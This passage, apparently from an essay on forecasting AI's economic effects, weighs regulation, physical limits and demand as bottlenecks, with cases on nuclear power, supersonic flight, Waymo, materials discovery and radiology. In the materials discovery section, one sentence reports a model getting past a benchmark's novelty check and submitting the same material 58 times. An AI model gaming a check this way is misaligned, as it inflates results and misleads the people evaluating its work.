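- Transport: rules on the size of train crews, high construction costs for transit and a ban on supersonic flight over land.
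- Health: slow adoption of new methods, and the cost of clinical trials.

Dourado doubts that better software would do much about any of these. He was sure AI would disrupt media, which has few such rules, but he estimates that media makes up perhaps 2 percent of world GDP.

In The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang put health, housing, energy and transport together at over a third of American GDP. Health spending is now nearly a fifth, housing is about a sixth, and energy and transport add a few percent each.

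The size of these sectors doesn't prove Dourado's point by itself. If they make up a third of the economy and never improve, while everything else becomes infinitely productive, GDP still grows. With s at two thirds and no movement of money or staff, the ceiling formula gives a GDP 1.6 times as large if σ is 0.3, and three times as large if σ is 0.5. Dourado's argument therefore also requires AI to do fairly little for the other two thirds. A commenter on the forum thread *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* suggests that semiconductors alone could become the main driver of faster growth by about 2030 if the industry grew 100 percent a year, or by about 2040 at 30 percent. That growth would take a lot of electricity, though, so it would still depend on energy, one of the four sectors.

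Ramani and Wang go further than Dourado, arguing that technical, social and legal hurdles reinforce each other, so clearing some may achieve little while the rest remain. A forecaster who tests the hurdles one at a time could wrongly dismiss them all. AI may also raise some hurdles. Ramani and Wang quote the journalist Callum Williams, who points out that an opponent of a building project can now produce a 1,000-page objection in five minutes, and that someone then has to answer it.

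### Whether the rule is what binds

A rule can forbid something for fifty years without being the reason it doesn't happen. The rule may reflect real doubt about safety, or few people may be willing to pay for what it forbids. Four kinds of evidence help to show whether the binding constraint is the rule, doubt about safety or low demand.

| Evidence | If the rule binds | If something else binds |
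|---|---|---|
| Places without the rule | The activity thrives there | It is just as rare there |
| Exemptions | Many people apply and pay | Few apply, even when approval is easy |
| The years before the rule | The activity was growing | It was already in decline |
| The years after repeal | It grows quickly | Little changes, or another obstacle appears |

Liability can have the same effect as a rule. Suppose a hospital would save $50 a scan by letting AI read scans alone, but each scan would carry an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 million claim. The expected cost of the extra claims is $100 a scan, so the hospital keeps its radiologists even if no law requires them. Repealing a supervision rule would not change that decision, but cheaper insurance might.

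To estimate how much of a delay is due to rules, forecasters should ask how much earlier the outcome would have arrived without them. If a permit takes ten years and developing the machine takes eight, and both start at the same time, removing the permit requirement would save two years. The rule therefore accounts for 20 percent of the ten-year wait, even though the permit process lasted the whole time.

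### Nuclear power

Builders in different countries have used the same reactor designs under different regulators, which gives an unusually direct comparison.

| Reactor | Design | Construction began | First power to the grid | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanmen 1, China | AP1000 | 2009 | 2018 | 9 |
| Vogtle 3, United States | AP1000 | 2013 | 2023 | 10 |
| Taishan 1, China | EPR | 2009 | 2018 | 9 |
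| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | EPR | 2005 | 2022 | 17 |
| Flamanville 3, France | EPR | 2007 | 2024 | 17 |

The two AP1000s took almost the same time to build, so American rules probably added little to that design's construction time. Both were among the first of their kind, and both teams had trouble with parts that nobody had made before. The EPRs took eight years longer in Europe than in China. Stricter regulators explain some of that gap, but China also had crews building many reactors at once. At Flamanville, the regulator made the owner repair faulty welds, a delay caused as much by bad work as by regulation.

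Costs rose with the delays, from about $14 billion to about $35 billion for Vogtle's two new reactors and from €3.3 billion to about €13 billion for Flamanville. Chinese builders spend several times less per unit of capacity.

Vogtle's owners applied for a license in 2008 and received it in 2012, so licensing took about four of the 15 years from application to first power. In May 2025 an executive order required the American regulator to decide such applications within 18 months. That deadline might have saved Vogtle's owners a little over two years. Rules also caused some redesign and extra inspection during construction. A fair guess is that rules account for between a quarter and a half of the time an American reactor takes. They explain less of why so few companies ordered one, because gas was cheap for years and American demand for electricity barely grew.

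### Supersonic flight over land

The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, after test flights had angered people on the ground. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) that it wanted to protect people from sonic booms, but researchers could not then identify an acceptable level of boom. The FAA therefore banned supersonic speed instead of setting a noise limit.

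The ban on supersonic flight over land now covers flights it was never meant to prevent. When an aircraft flies at the right height and speed, the air bends its sonic boom upward before it reaches the ground, as Boom Supersonic demonstrated in February 2025. The FAA proposes to allow any flight whose boom adds no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot of pressure at the surface.

The FAA has granted only four exemptions, in 2003, 2010, 2024 and 2026, but this is weak evidence of low demand. Exemptions cover only research and testing in isolated areas, so no airline had a reason to ask for one.

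Ocean routes are a better test because the ban never applied there. Concorde crossed the Atlantic until 2003, but airlines flew only 14 of them and nobody has built a successor, which suggests that cost was a serious obstacle. E&E News' *Trump targets speed-of-sound ban for airliners* cites analysts who expect the new planes to burn at least seven times as much fuel per passenger as ordinary ones. The test is imperfect because the ban could also have prevented planes that would have flown mostly over water. An airliner costs billions to develop, and a manufacturer that can't sell it for overland routes may never recover the money. The ban may explain around half of the gap since Concorde, but the evidence is too thin for a more precise estimate.

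Future delays depend less on the ban. The FAA has yet to set noise limits for takeoff and landing, so it expects no manufacturer to apply for certification because of this proposal alone. Its cost estimate assumes that no operator will seek to fly in the first two years. When President Trump ordered the repeal in June 2025, E&E News reported that the companies had not begun testing or producing their engines. Ramani and Wang describe this pattern, in which removing one obstacle reveals the next.

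NASA's X-59, an experimental plane shaped to soften its sonic boom, first flew faster than sound on June 5, 2026 (D'Urso, 2026, *NASA’s X-59 QueSST Goes Supersonic*). Its results could eventually support a looser limit. The current proposal would not allow a softened boom above 0.11 pounds, and the FAA doesn't expect an international standard for such booms before 2031.

### Robotaxis

Self-driving cars were a favorite example for sceptics. Ramani and Wang cite a review of industry predictions since 1960, in which all 27 predictions whose dates had passed were wrong. By October 2026 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was running driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger 2026) lists ten more countries where the company plans to start. So the long earlier delay was mostly technical, and the useful question is how far rules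 now limit growth.

California has some of the strictest robotaxi rules of any state, but it also has more than half of the Waymo cars in a Bloomberg estimate reported by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. The estimate is over 1,200 cars in San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles, compared with over 500 in Phoenix and over 300 in Austin, which both have lighter rules. Waymo started in California and has rich, dense markets there, so strict permits may still have slowed its growth, but they clearly didn't stop it.

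A second test came in mid-August 2026, when California's utilities commission let Waymo expand from five counties to 18. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week in September, up from 288,000 in July and August. Most of that increase probably came from Waymo's return to freeways at the end of July, after more than two months off them, rather than from the rule change. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of service within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The new areas included Nashville and Orlando as well as parts of California, which suggests that Waymo was following its own schedule rather than waiting for permits.

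Waymo's plans also suggest that the number of cars is a limit. It has about 4,000 and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, paid for partly with $5 billion of new debt (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). That requires growth of about 12 percent a month. It wants 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in little over two months (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). But in California, Waymo's cars drove 47.9 percent of their miles without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have more cars than demand requires, or that it is moving cars into new territory.

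Rules probably account for less than a fifth of the remaining delay in the cities where Waymo already operates, but they are the reason there are no robotaxis where the law still requires a driver. Dropping that requirement could add fewer robotaxis nationally than this suggests, because a company that is short of cars would have to take them from one city to serve another.

Many of these rules reflect real doubt about safety, which only data from driving can resolve. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data. That count includes even minor contact, which human drivers rarely report, so it is hard to compare with collision counts for human drivers.

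Deaths are easier to compare but much rarer. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate is lower. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo drives 50 million miles a quarter, so it covers that distance in 15 months. A fleet a tenth of the size would need more than twelve years. A rule that keeps a fleet small because its safety is uncertain therefore also delays the evidence needed to resolve that uncertainty.

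### Rules on AI itself

Rules on AI can limit many outcomes at once. Laboratories have withheld some models voluntarily, and in December 2026 bills to regulate advanced AI were pending in the US Congress. Voluntary limits and laws need different forecasts because a company can quickly reverse its own decision, and a competitor may release a similar model anyway. A law covers every developer in the country but takes longer to pass or repeal.

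Withholding a model delays an outcome only if the lack of that model was the binding constraint. If a new power line needs three years of hearings and its engineers can finish the design in one year, a six-month wait for a better design model doesn't delay the line. The same wait could delay a mathematical proof by the full six months.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, list three ways in which governments could slow AI's economic effects. Each enters the forecast at a different point:

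- Restrictions on large training runs limit what AI can do.
- Bans on unsupervised AI in places such as hospitals and courtrooms keep a person in the process. If that person's work takes 10 percent of the original time, Amdahl's law allows a speedup of at most 10, however good the AI becomes.
- Strict copyright rules on training data make AI more expensive to develop and less profitable.

Restrictions on training get weaker over time unless governments tighten them. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two estimates from computer vision, in which the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 9 or every 16 months. At those rates, a training run just under a fixed computing limit would, after three years, match one that needs 5 to 16 times as much computing today.

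### Whether rules give way to large gains

Dourado treats rules as fixed unless people do the political work of changing them. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that nobody has tried to regulate a technology as valuable as AI. They judge it "unlikely" that regulation of AI will block explosive growth, defined as world output growing more than 30 percent a year. They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than nuclear energy regulation. Arms control has been imperfect because governments badly wanted the weapons.

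Erdil and Besiroglu's main historical case is England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took both abroad from the 1780s, and by the 1840s the government had given up on the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation could still delay AI's effects.

This argument is convincing for the development of AI, because a country that forbids it may fall behind its rivals. It is much weaker for the four sectors. Smugglers could carry a spinning machine out of England, but an apartment building in San Francisco has to be built under the rules that apply there. Large gains for a country also do little to change a rule if the people who control the rule would lose from the change. Ramani and Wang give the example of London Underground drivers, who earn close to twice the national median although the technology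 to replace some or all of their work has existed for decades.

AI could also make rules cheaper to follow by drafting applications, searching old cases and running noise models. This would hardly matter for supersonic flight, where the delay comes from deciding what the rule should be. The FAA estimates that each exemption costs the applicant about $111,000 in administration and the agency about $59,000. It expects 15 applications over five years, for a total of $2.5 million, which is trivial compared with the cost of developing an airliner.

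Faster paperwork matters more where officials have a backlog of routine cases, but opponents of a project can use the same AI tools to file objections. If AI triples the number of objections to a building project and halves the time needed to answer each, the planning office spends 50 percent more time answering them.

### Dating a rule change

A rule's age gives a first estimate of how much longer it will last. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events with little history, a rule that has survived n years has an m/(n + m + 1) chance of falling within the next m years. In early 2025 the supersonic ban had survived about 52 years, which gives a 2 percent chance of it falling within one year and 9 percent within five. These figures suit a rule that nobody is trying to change. Once a government starts the process of changing a rule, the forecaster should look at which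 steps remain and how late the earlier steps were completed.

The executive order of June 6, 2025 gave the FAA 180 days to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* reports that the agency published only a proposal, on July 2, 2026, 391 days after the order. Comments closed on August 17. A forecaster estimating whether a repeal will be in force by the end of 2027 might give 95 percent that the government still wants it, 75 percent that the FAA then finishes in time, and 90 percent that no court suspends the result. The product is 64 percent. The same reasoning might give 25 percent by June 2027, 50 percent by some point in autumn 2027, and 80 percent by the end of 2028.

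Congress may also act. The House passed a bill in March 2026 that would require the repeal within a year, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July. The FAA would still have to write the rule, so legislation is not a second, independent route to repeal. A new law would mainly raise the 75 percent, and only modestly, because the agency has already missed one deadline.

An outcome can remain unlikely even when the rule change it needs is likely. For an airline to carry passengers faster than sound over American land by the end of 2030, the repeal of the ban on such flights must be in force (say 85 percent), the FAA must have set takeoff and landing limits (80 percent), and a certified supersonic plane must be in service (15 percent). The FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026) promised a second proposal by the end of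 2026, so the rules could well be ready before the plane. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 10 percent, which would rise only to 15 percent if both rules were certain.

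## Outcomes limited by physical work and experiments

Even without any rules against supersonic flight, somebody would still have to build and test the airliner. Four kinds of physical limit can hold back an outcome like this, and they rise at very different speeds.

| Physical limit | What to measure | How fast it can grow |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and materials | Machines in service, hours each one runs, yearly supply of the scarcest material | US capital input grew 2.9% in 2024 |
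| Hands-on labor | Hours available from people with the skill | Under 1% a year from US population growth, faster if people change jobs |
| Processes with a fixed duration | Time from start to finish with no waiting | The duration stays the same, but more can run side by side |
| Data that only experiments can supply | Usable results per week, and the cost of each | As fast as laboratories can add equipment |

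The growth rates for capital and population come from *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution paper by Kording and Marinescu (2025). The paper contrasts these rates with the price of having AI do a given task, which halves about every six months. If both trends lasted ten years, the capital stock would grow by a third and the price of the AI task would fall to about a millionth of its starting level.

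An experiment's fixed duration limits how soon results arrive more than how many arrive. New parts for the military must pass tests that take years and cost tens of millions of dollars, according to *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon*, a non-specialist's account of a conference on AI and materials. Suppose a durability test takes two years. A company can test 100 alloys at once, but it gets no results for two years. If each round of tests depends on the one before, five rounds take ten years. AI can't shorten the test, but if it chose better candidates so that two rounds were enough, the company would save six years.

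### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu divide the economy into two sectors. The physical sector uses machines and hands-on labor to produce P. The intelligence sector uses AI and people to produce I, which covers all work that someone could do remotely. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, although they take a lot of thought, because somebody has to be there. Total output is

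Y = [τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where τ is the weight of the physical sector and ρ = 1 − 1/σ. As in Jones and Tonetti's formula, a σ below 1 means a ceiling. Here output levels off at τ^(1/ρ) × P, however fast AI improves. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation.

They set σ at 0.6 and τ at 0.2, and also try values of τ up to 0.35. The table uses their formula with P and I both starting at 1 and P held constant.

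| Intelligence multiplied by | Total output if τ = 0.2 | Total output if τ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7× | 1.5× |
| 10 | 4.4× | 2.9× |
| 100 | 8.7× | 4.3× |
| No limit | 11.2× | 4.8× |

Returns do level off, but with τ at 0.2 the ceiling is an economy eleven times as large. The model is a good argument that a ceiling exists, but that figure isn't a forecast and is a poor guide to the ceiling's height, because Kording and Marinescu chose 0.2 to illustrate a pattern in which automation first raises wages and then lowers them.

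Even the existence of a ceiling depends on the value Kording and Marinescu choose for σ. They say that nobody has measured σ between physical and intelligence work, so they borrow the figure for capital and labor in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital is more like a physical input and labor more like intelligence. But factory workers lift, weld and assemble, so the figure is a weak substitute that partly measures how easily machines replace manual work. In one of their simulations, which sets σ at 1.33, there is no ceiling.

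They also cite evidence that extra intelligence has had modest effects so far. Information technology added at most one percentage point to annual growth at its peak, and Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time. Both findings are consistent with a σ below 1, but also with slow adoption.

P can grow too, because office workers whose jobs AI takes over can move to physical work. About 30 percent of American workers have jobs that require them to use their feet or legs. If all other workers joined them, the hands-on workforce would more than triple. With Kording and Marinescu's settings for the physical sector, that would raise P by only about 70 percent, because the larger workforce would share the same tools and machines.

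### Physical work after general AI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He models an economy in which AI can do any work, given enough computing power. In his model, work is a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless the amount of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. His examples include feeding and sheltering people. He finds that computers eventually take over all bottleneck work, after which output grows as fast as computing power does.

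Restrepo reasons that if AI did only some of the essential tasks, the output of those tasks would keep growing while the output of the tasks left to humans stayed fixed. At some point it would become worthwhile to move computing to the human tasks. This argument applies to physical work only because Restrepo assumes that computers can control the necessary machines.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, instead assumes that some physical tasks are impossible to automate. These tasks remain bottlenecks in the model, and the people who do them keep a lasting share of income. Moravec's paradox is the observation that moving and handling things, which people find easy, are far harder for computers than logic or mathematics.

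Bara also gives an example in which physical work can be automated, but an hour of it takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of mental work. In this example, the world's computing grows by about 22 percent a year, and AI has enough computing to take over the mental work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92.

The 92-year estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. If computing doubled every year, the wait would be 27 years. The estimates Bara cites put the gap between physical and mental work between a hundredfold and ten-millionfold, and the example uses the top of that range. With a hundredfold gap, the wait is 35 years, even at the slower growth rate. The example also leaves out better algorithms. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, report that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms improved language models as much as 22,000 times more computing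 would have. If the software that controls robots improved that quickly, the wait would fall from 92 years to 14. The cost of computing is therefore a reason to expect a delay. A permanent bottleneck would require tasks that no machine can ever do, and Bara assumes such tasks exist but doesn't demonstrate it.

Thompson and colleagues raise a more serious problem for Restrepo, which is that AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labor. AI might run a mine, but it can't increase the amount of rare earths in the ground. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of these inputs, which seems likely for energy but less likely for building land in a popular city.

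### What free thinking would save on a house

*Cost of Constructing a Home-2024* (Lynch, 2025) gives average costs from a survey of 41 American builders, whose typical new house sold for about $665,000. The table shows what would happen if design, management, selling and paperwork cost nothing.

| Part of the price | In 2024 | If thinking were free |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | $6,000 | $0 |
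| Building permit fees | $8,000 | $0 |
| Overhead, marketing and sales commission | $63,000 | $0 |
| Finished lot | $91,000 | $91,000 |
| Materials and site labor | $401,000 | $401,000 |
| Impact, water and sewer fees | $13,000 | $13,000 |
| Financing | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Builder's profit | $73,000 | $73,000 |
| Total | $665,000 | $588,000 |

The price falls by 11.6 percent, so the same money would buy about 13 percent more houses. This overstates the saving because overhead includes costs such as office rent and insurance. But it also leaves out the time subcontractors spend on estimates and schedules, because Lynch counts their whole bill as construction cost. If such office work made up a tenth of the $401,000, the saving would rise to 17.6 percent. Better designs might also use less material.

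Buyers might not get all of the saving. Where lots are scarce, builders with lower costs can bid more for them, so some of the saving would go to landowners.

The survey doesn't separate materials from site labor. If site labor is 40 percent of the $401,000, or about $161,000, halving its cost would save about $80,000, slightly more than making all the thinking free.

### Materials discovery

AI has already made candidate materials plentiful. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) reports that Google DeepMind's GNoME system proposed 2.2 million new crystals and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable.

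Freethink's *Google AI discovers 2.2 million new materials for a host of technologies* reported at the time that researchers had independently made 736 of GNoME's predicted crystals in laboratories, a small fraction of the total. Because that work was independent, the figure supports GNoME's accuracy but doesn't show that its list led anyone to a new material. Researchers who examined part of the list found no "strikingly novel compounds", according to 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*. None of the crystals is known to be in commercial use, and *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon*, a conference account, mentions no new material that had come out of the project.

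One obstacle is knowing how to make the materials that AI models propose. For its *Material Discovery Bench*, the company Discovered Materials asked seven models to find materials that could carry heat out of stacked computer chips. The models found more than 500 by computation, but only one came with a recipe that a reviewer would try, and the company is now trying it. A laboratory run takes hours and often costs hundreds of dollars. At $500 each, one attempt at all 500 would cost $250,000, so money is not the obstacle. The number of candidates is also a bad outcome to forecast, because duplicates can inflate it. In one run, Claude Fable 5 got past the novelty check and submitted the same material 58 times.

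Writing a recipe for a material is mental work, and newer models may do it better, but much of the necessary knowledge may not exist yet. A material's properties depend on the order of the steps used to make it, and results from different laboratories are hard to combine because vacuum chambers get dirty and instruments drift. Simulation can't fully replace experiments. For example, a standard database of simulated materials lists germanium, a semiconductor, as a conductor.

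Automated laboratories are making this data much faster to collect. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley reported 41 new compounds in 17 days, though Helix (2026) notes that chemists disputed whether all of them were new. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the company could make and characterize more than 25 alloys a day. At 25 a day, one laboratory would need about 42 years to get through 380,000 materials, and a hundred laboratories would need five months. The Trienens Institute describes a robotic laboratory that tested 300 catalysts, with people adjusting its model after every round, and found the best one about 165 times faster than conventional screening would have.

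Screening materials 165 times faster can still yield only a small gain overall. If a new aircraft alloy takes three years to find and nine more to qualify and put into mass production, finding it 165 times faster cuts the total from twelve years to about nine. A forecaster should therefore expect a steep rise in the number of materials that laboratories test each year, but a much smaller rise by 2030 in the number that manufacturers use.

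### If robots do the physical work

AI could do much of this physical work through robots. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* argues that existing robots could do far more with better control. Poor simulations limit their training, and AI could help improve those simulations well before it can do everything a person can.

Waymo's driverless cars are good evidence that robots can do skilled physical work among the public, and automated laboratories show that robots can do such work around the clock. Both operate in places that people have mapped or arranged for them, whereas a half-built house changes every day.

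A robot's abilities matter more than its price, because the machines are already fairly cheap. Kording and Marinescu put the average price of an industrial robot at over $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, although the 2025 figure is a projection from 2021. A $20,000 robot that works 4,000 hours a year for five years costs $1 an hour, before electricity, repairs and the engineering needed to set it up. Even at ten times that price, it would cost less than a carpenter.

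The number of robots matters too. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, and the number in use grew by 9 percent to about 4.7 million. At that rate, the number in use doubles every eight years.

The next table shows how much the forecast depends on this doubling time. It assumes that the United States starts with 500,000 robots, that each robot can replace one of the country's roughly 47 million hands-on workers at half the cost, and that robots replace workers evenly across all physical jobs. The last column applies this to the house, with labor at 40 percent of the $401,000.

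| Robots double every | Robots after ten years | Share of hands-on work | Fall in the price of the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 1.2 million | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| 4 years | 2.8 million | 6% | 0.7% |
| 2 years | 16 million | 34% | 4% |
| 1 year | Over 47 million by year seven | 100% | 12% |

Waymo's expansion plan implies doubling its fleet about every six months, but Waymo buys a small share of the tens of millions of cars that the industry already makes each year. Robot makers as a whole would first have to build factories and find enough motors, gears and magnets. Orders for those parts and factories under construction are the best guide to which row applies over the next few years. The doubling time could also shorten if robots did more of the work of building robots.

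Better control software instead raises the number of useful robots at the start. If it made ten times as many existing robots useful, it would save 3.3 doublings. That is 27 years if the number of robots doubles every eight years, but only about three if it doubles every year, so better software matters most if robots remain slow to build.

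## Outcomes limited by demand and adoption

If robots and free design made houses cheaper, the number built would still depend on how many more people wanted one at the lower price. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If ε is the same at every price, then

new quantity / old quantity = (new price / old price)^(−ε).

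The table shows the effect of a 90 percent fall in price.

| Elasticity | Quantity sold | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 0.1× |
| 0.3 | 2× | 0.2× |
| 1 | 10× | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32× | 3.2× |

With an elasticity of 0.3, people buy twice as much at a tenth of the price, so total spending falls by four fifths. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy about 32 times as much, and spending roughly triples. Whenever the elasticity is below 1, spending falls as the product gets cheaper. If the price fell because each worker now produces ten times as much, the industry would need a fifth of its workers in the first case and over three times as many in the second.

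Food is the classic example of a market with limited demand, because people who already eat enough don't eat ten times more when food is cheap. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do now, although farms produce far more. Americans spent about 17 percent of their disposable income on food in 1960 and have spent around 11 percent in recent years. Rising incomes explain part of that fall, since appetites did not grow with them.

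AI will rarely cut a product's total price by 90 percent. In the house example above, making the thinking free lowered the price by 11.6 percent. If buyers got all of that saving, sales would rise by 4 percent with an elasticity of 0.3 and by 20 percent with an elasticity of 1.5. Most estimates of ε also come from small price changes, so they are a weak guide to the effects of very large ones.

### Radiology since 2016

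In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In 2025 Hinton clarified that he had meant only analyzing images.

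Early radiology software was poor. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. By 2010, American clinics used them for about 74 percent of these scans. In one study, clinics that adopted such a program performed 20 percent more biopsies but did not find more cancer. A much better model, CheXNet, beat a panel of radiologists at detecting pneumonia in 2017. By 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared over 700 radiology models, but most looked for one finding in one type of image, and their accuracy could drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a different hospital.

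In 2026 the software became broader and more autonomous. The FDA cleared a program that finds several kinds of chest abnormality and is built on a foundation model, a large model trained for general use (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). The agency also gave a tool that drafts chest X-ray reports a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but is not approval (Imaging Technology News, 2026, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*). In Europe, the German company Vara won clearance for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist looking at them (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*).

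Vara's system could save radiologists a lot of reading. According to Pixel Magazine's *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista* (2026), most European screening programs have two people read each mammogram, and Vara estimates that 97 percent turn out normal. If the AI cleared 600 of every 1,000 mammograms by itself and two radiologists read each of the rest, the number of readings would fall from 2,000 to 800.

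Hinton's forecast was too early for most scans and much less accurate for jobs. The American figures below come from AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* and the British ones from the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| US radiologists | 34,328 (2010) | 38,306 (2022) |
| US radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.1 (2010) | 11.5 (2022) |
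| US training positions | 1,090 (2010) | 1,449 (2025) |
| UK shortfall of consultant radiologists | 29% (2024) | 32% (2025) |
| UK departments with a hiring freeze | 19% (2024) | 38% (2025) |

The number of radiologists is a poor measure of demand for them, because training places limit how many there can be. In Britain, 11 doctors applied for each place in 2025. A fall in demand would show up first in vacancies and pay, and neither suggests one yet. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports 7,469 American job postings in May 2026 and average pay of $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. But only 1,470 of the postings, equal to about 4 percent of the workforce, had been open for more than 60 days. The rest may be mostly normal turnover.

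The British shortfall also needs careful interpretation, because the College represents radiologists and counts how many the health service needs for safe care rather than how many it can afford. In departments with a hiring freeze, the budget is the binding constraint. Yet hospitals spent £362 million on outside companies, overtime and temporary staff to clear their backlogs, enough to employ more consultants than the College estimates are missing.

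### Why radiologists are still busy

Demand for scans has grown quickly, with American radiologists' caseloads rising 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. Faster reading can add to demand, as happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images. Mousa reports that the typical wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients discharged from emergency departments, and that imaging per insured American rose 60 percent from 2000 to 2008. At one Canadian hospital, going digital made radiologists 27 percent more productive with plain X-rays and 98 percent more productive with CT scans. If American hospitals gained as much, reading time per insured patient rose by 26 percent if all the scans were X-rays, and fell by 19 percent if all were CT. The true mix lies between the two, so the absence of radiologist layoffs isn't surprising.

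Most of the recent growth probably has other causes. The Royal College of Radiologists cites an aging population and new guidelines that call for more scans. It also suspects that doctors order scans in place of a physical examination or a senior colleague's opinion.

Radiologists also advise other doctors, supervise scans and teach, and some perform procedures. Reading scans took 36 percent of their time in a 2012 study of three hospitals that Mousa cites, and takes 48 percent in the British census. If reading took no time and each patient still needed the same amount of other work, then by Amdahl's law each radiologist could handle 1.6 times as many patients by the first figure and 1.9 times by the second. Britain needs about 1.5 times its present capacity, so either increase would end the shortage. But the number of complex scans has been growing by 5.9 percent a year, which would use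 up the spare capacity within five years if hospitals hired nobody.

Payment and liability rules also limit adoption. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. One exception is IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the eye for diabetic damage without a doctor. Its maker agrees to cover the clinic's losses from a wrong diagnosis if the clinic follows the instructions.

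However, the software has so far saved little time, which may be enough to explain the past decade. In the British census, 58 percent of departments use AI to help interpret images. Of these, 13 percent say it reduced their workload, 15 percent say it increased it, and the rest see no change. One radiologist has to check the AI's findings on strokes, often disagrees with them, and then has to explain why in the report. Until reading scans gets faster, nobody can observe how many more scans doctors would order as a result.

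The explanations lead to different forecasts.

| Main explanation | What should happen as the software improves | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Growing demand for scans | Scans increase about as fast as reading speeds up, so radiologists stay busy | Scans ordered at hospitals where reports become faster |
| Other tasks | Reading shrinks as a share of the job, and most hospital posts survive | Hiring by remote firms, whose radiologists mainly read |
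| Liability and payment rules | Little changes until a rule does, then reading hours fall quickly | European screening programs that adopt Vara |
| Software that saves little time | Reading hours fall as broader models spread, without any rule change | The share of departments reporting a lower workload |

Weak software was probably the main constraint until 2025, and rules will probably matter more from now on. The head of New York City's public hospitals believes that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this. Europe's experience with Vara should help to show whether AI can replace radiologists in reading mammograms, but mammograms are unusually standardized and most are normal, so the results may not apply to other scans.

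Long-range projections that leave AI out are hard to defend. The American College of Radiology expects the number of radiologists to grow by 20.9 percent by 2055 and imaging to grow by 17 to 25 percent, and concludes that the shortage will persist. When radiologists objected that AI would surely change something in 30 years, the lead researcher called the criticism "fair", according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055*. If reading takes 36 percent of radiologists' time, halving their reading time would raise their capacity by 22 percent, enough to cover nearly all of the projected growth in imaging.

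If reading scans gets much faster, the next limit may be the number of technologists who take them. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920, roughly 600 fewer than expected for its size, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Mike Jones, 2026).

### Demand that machines may not satisfy

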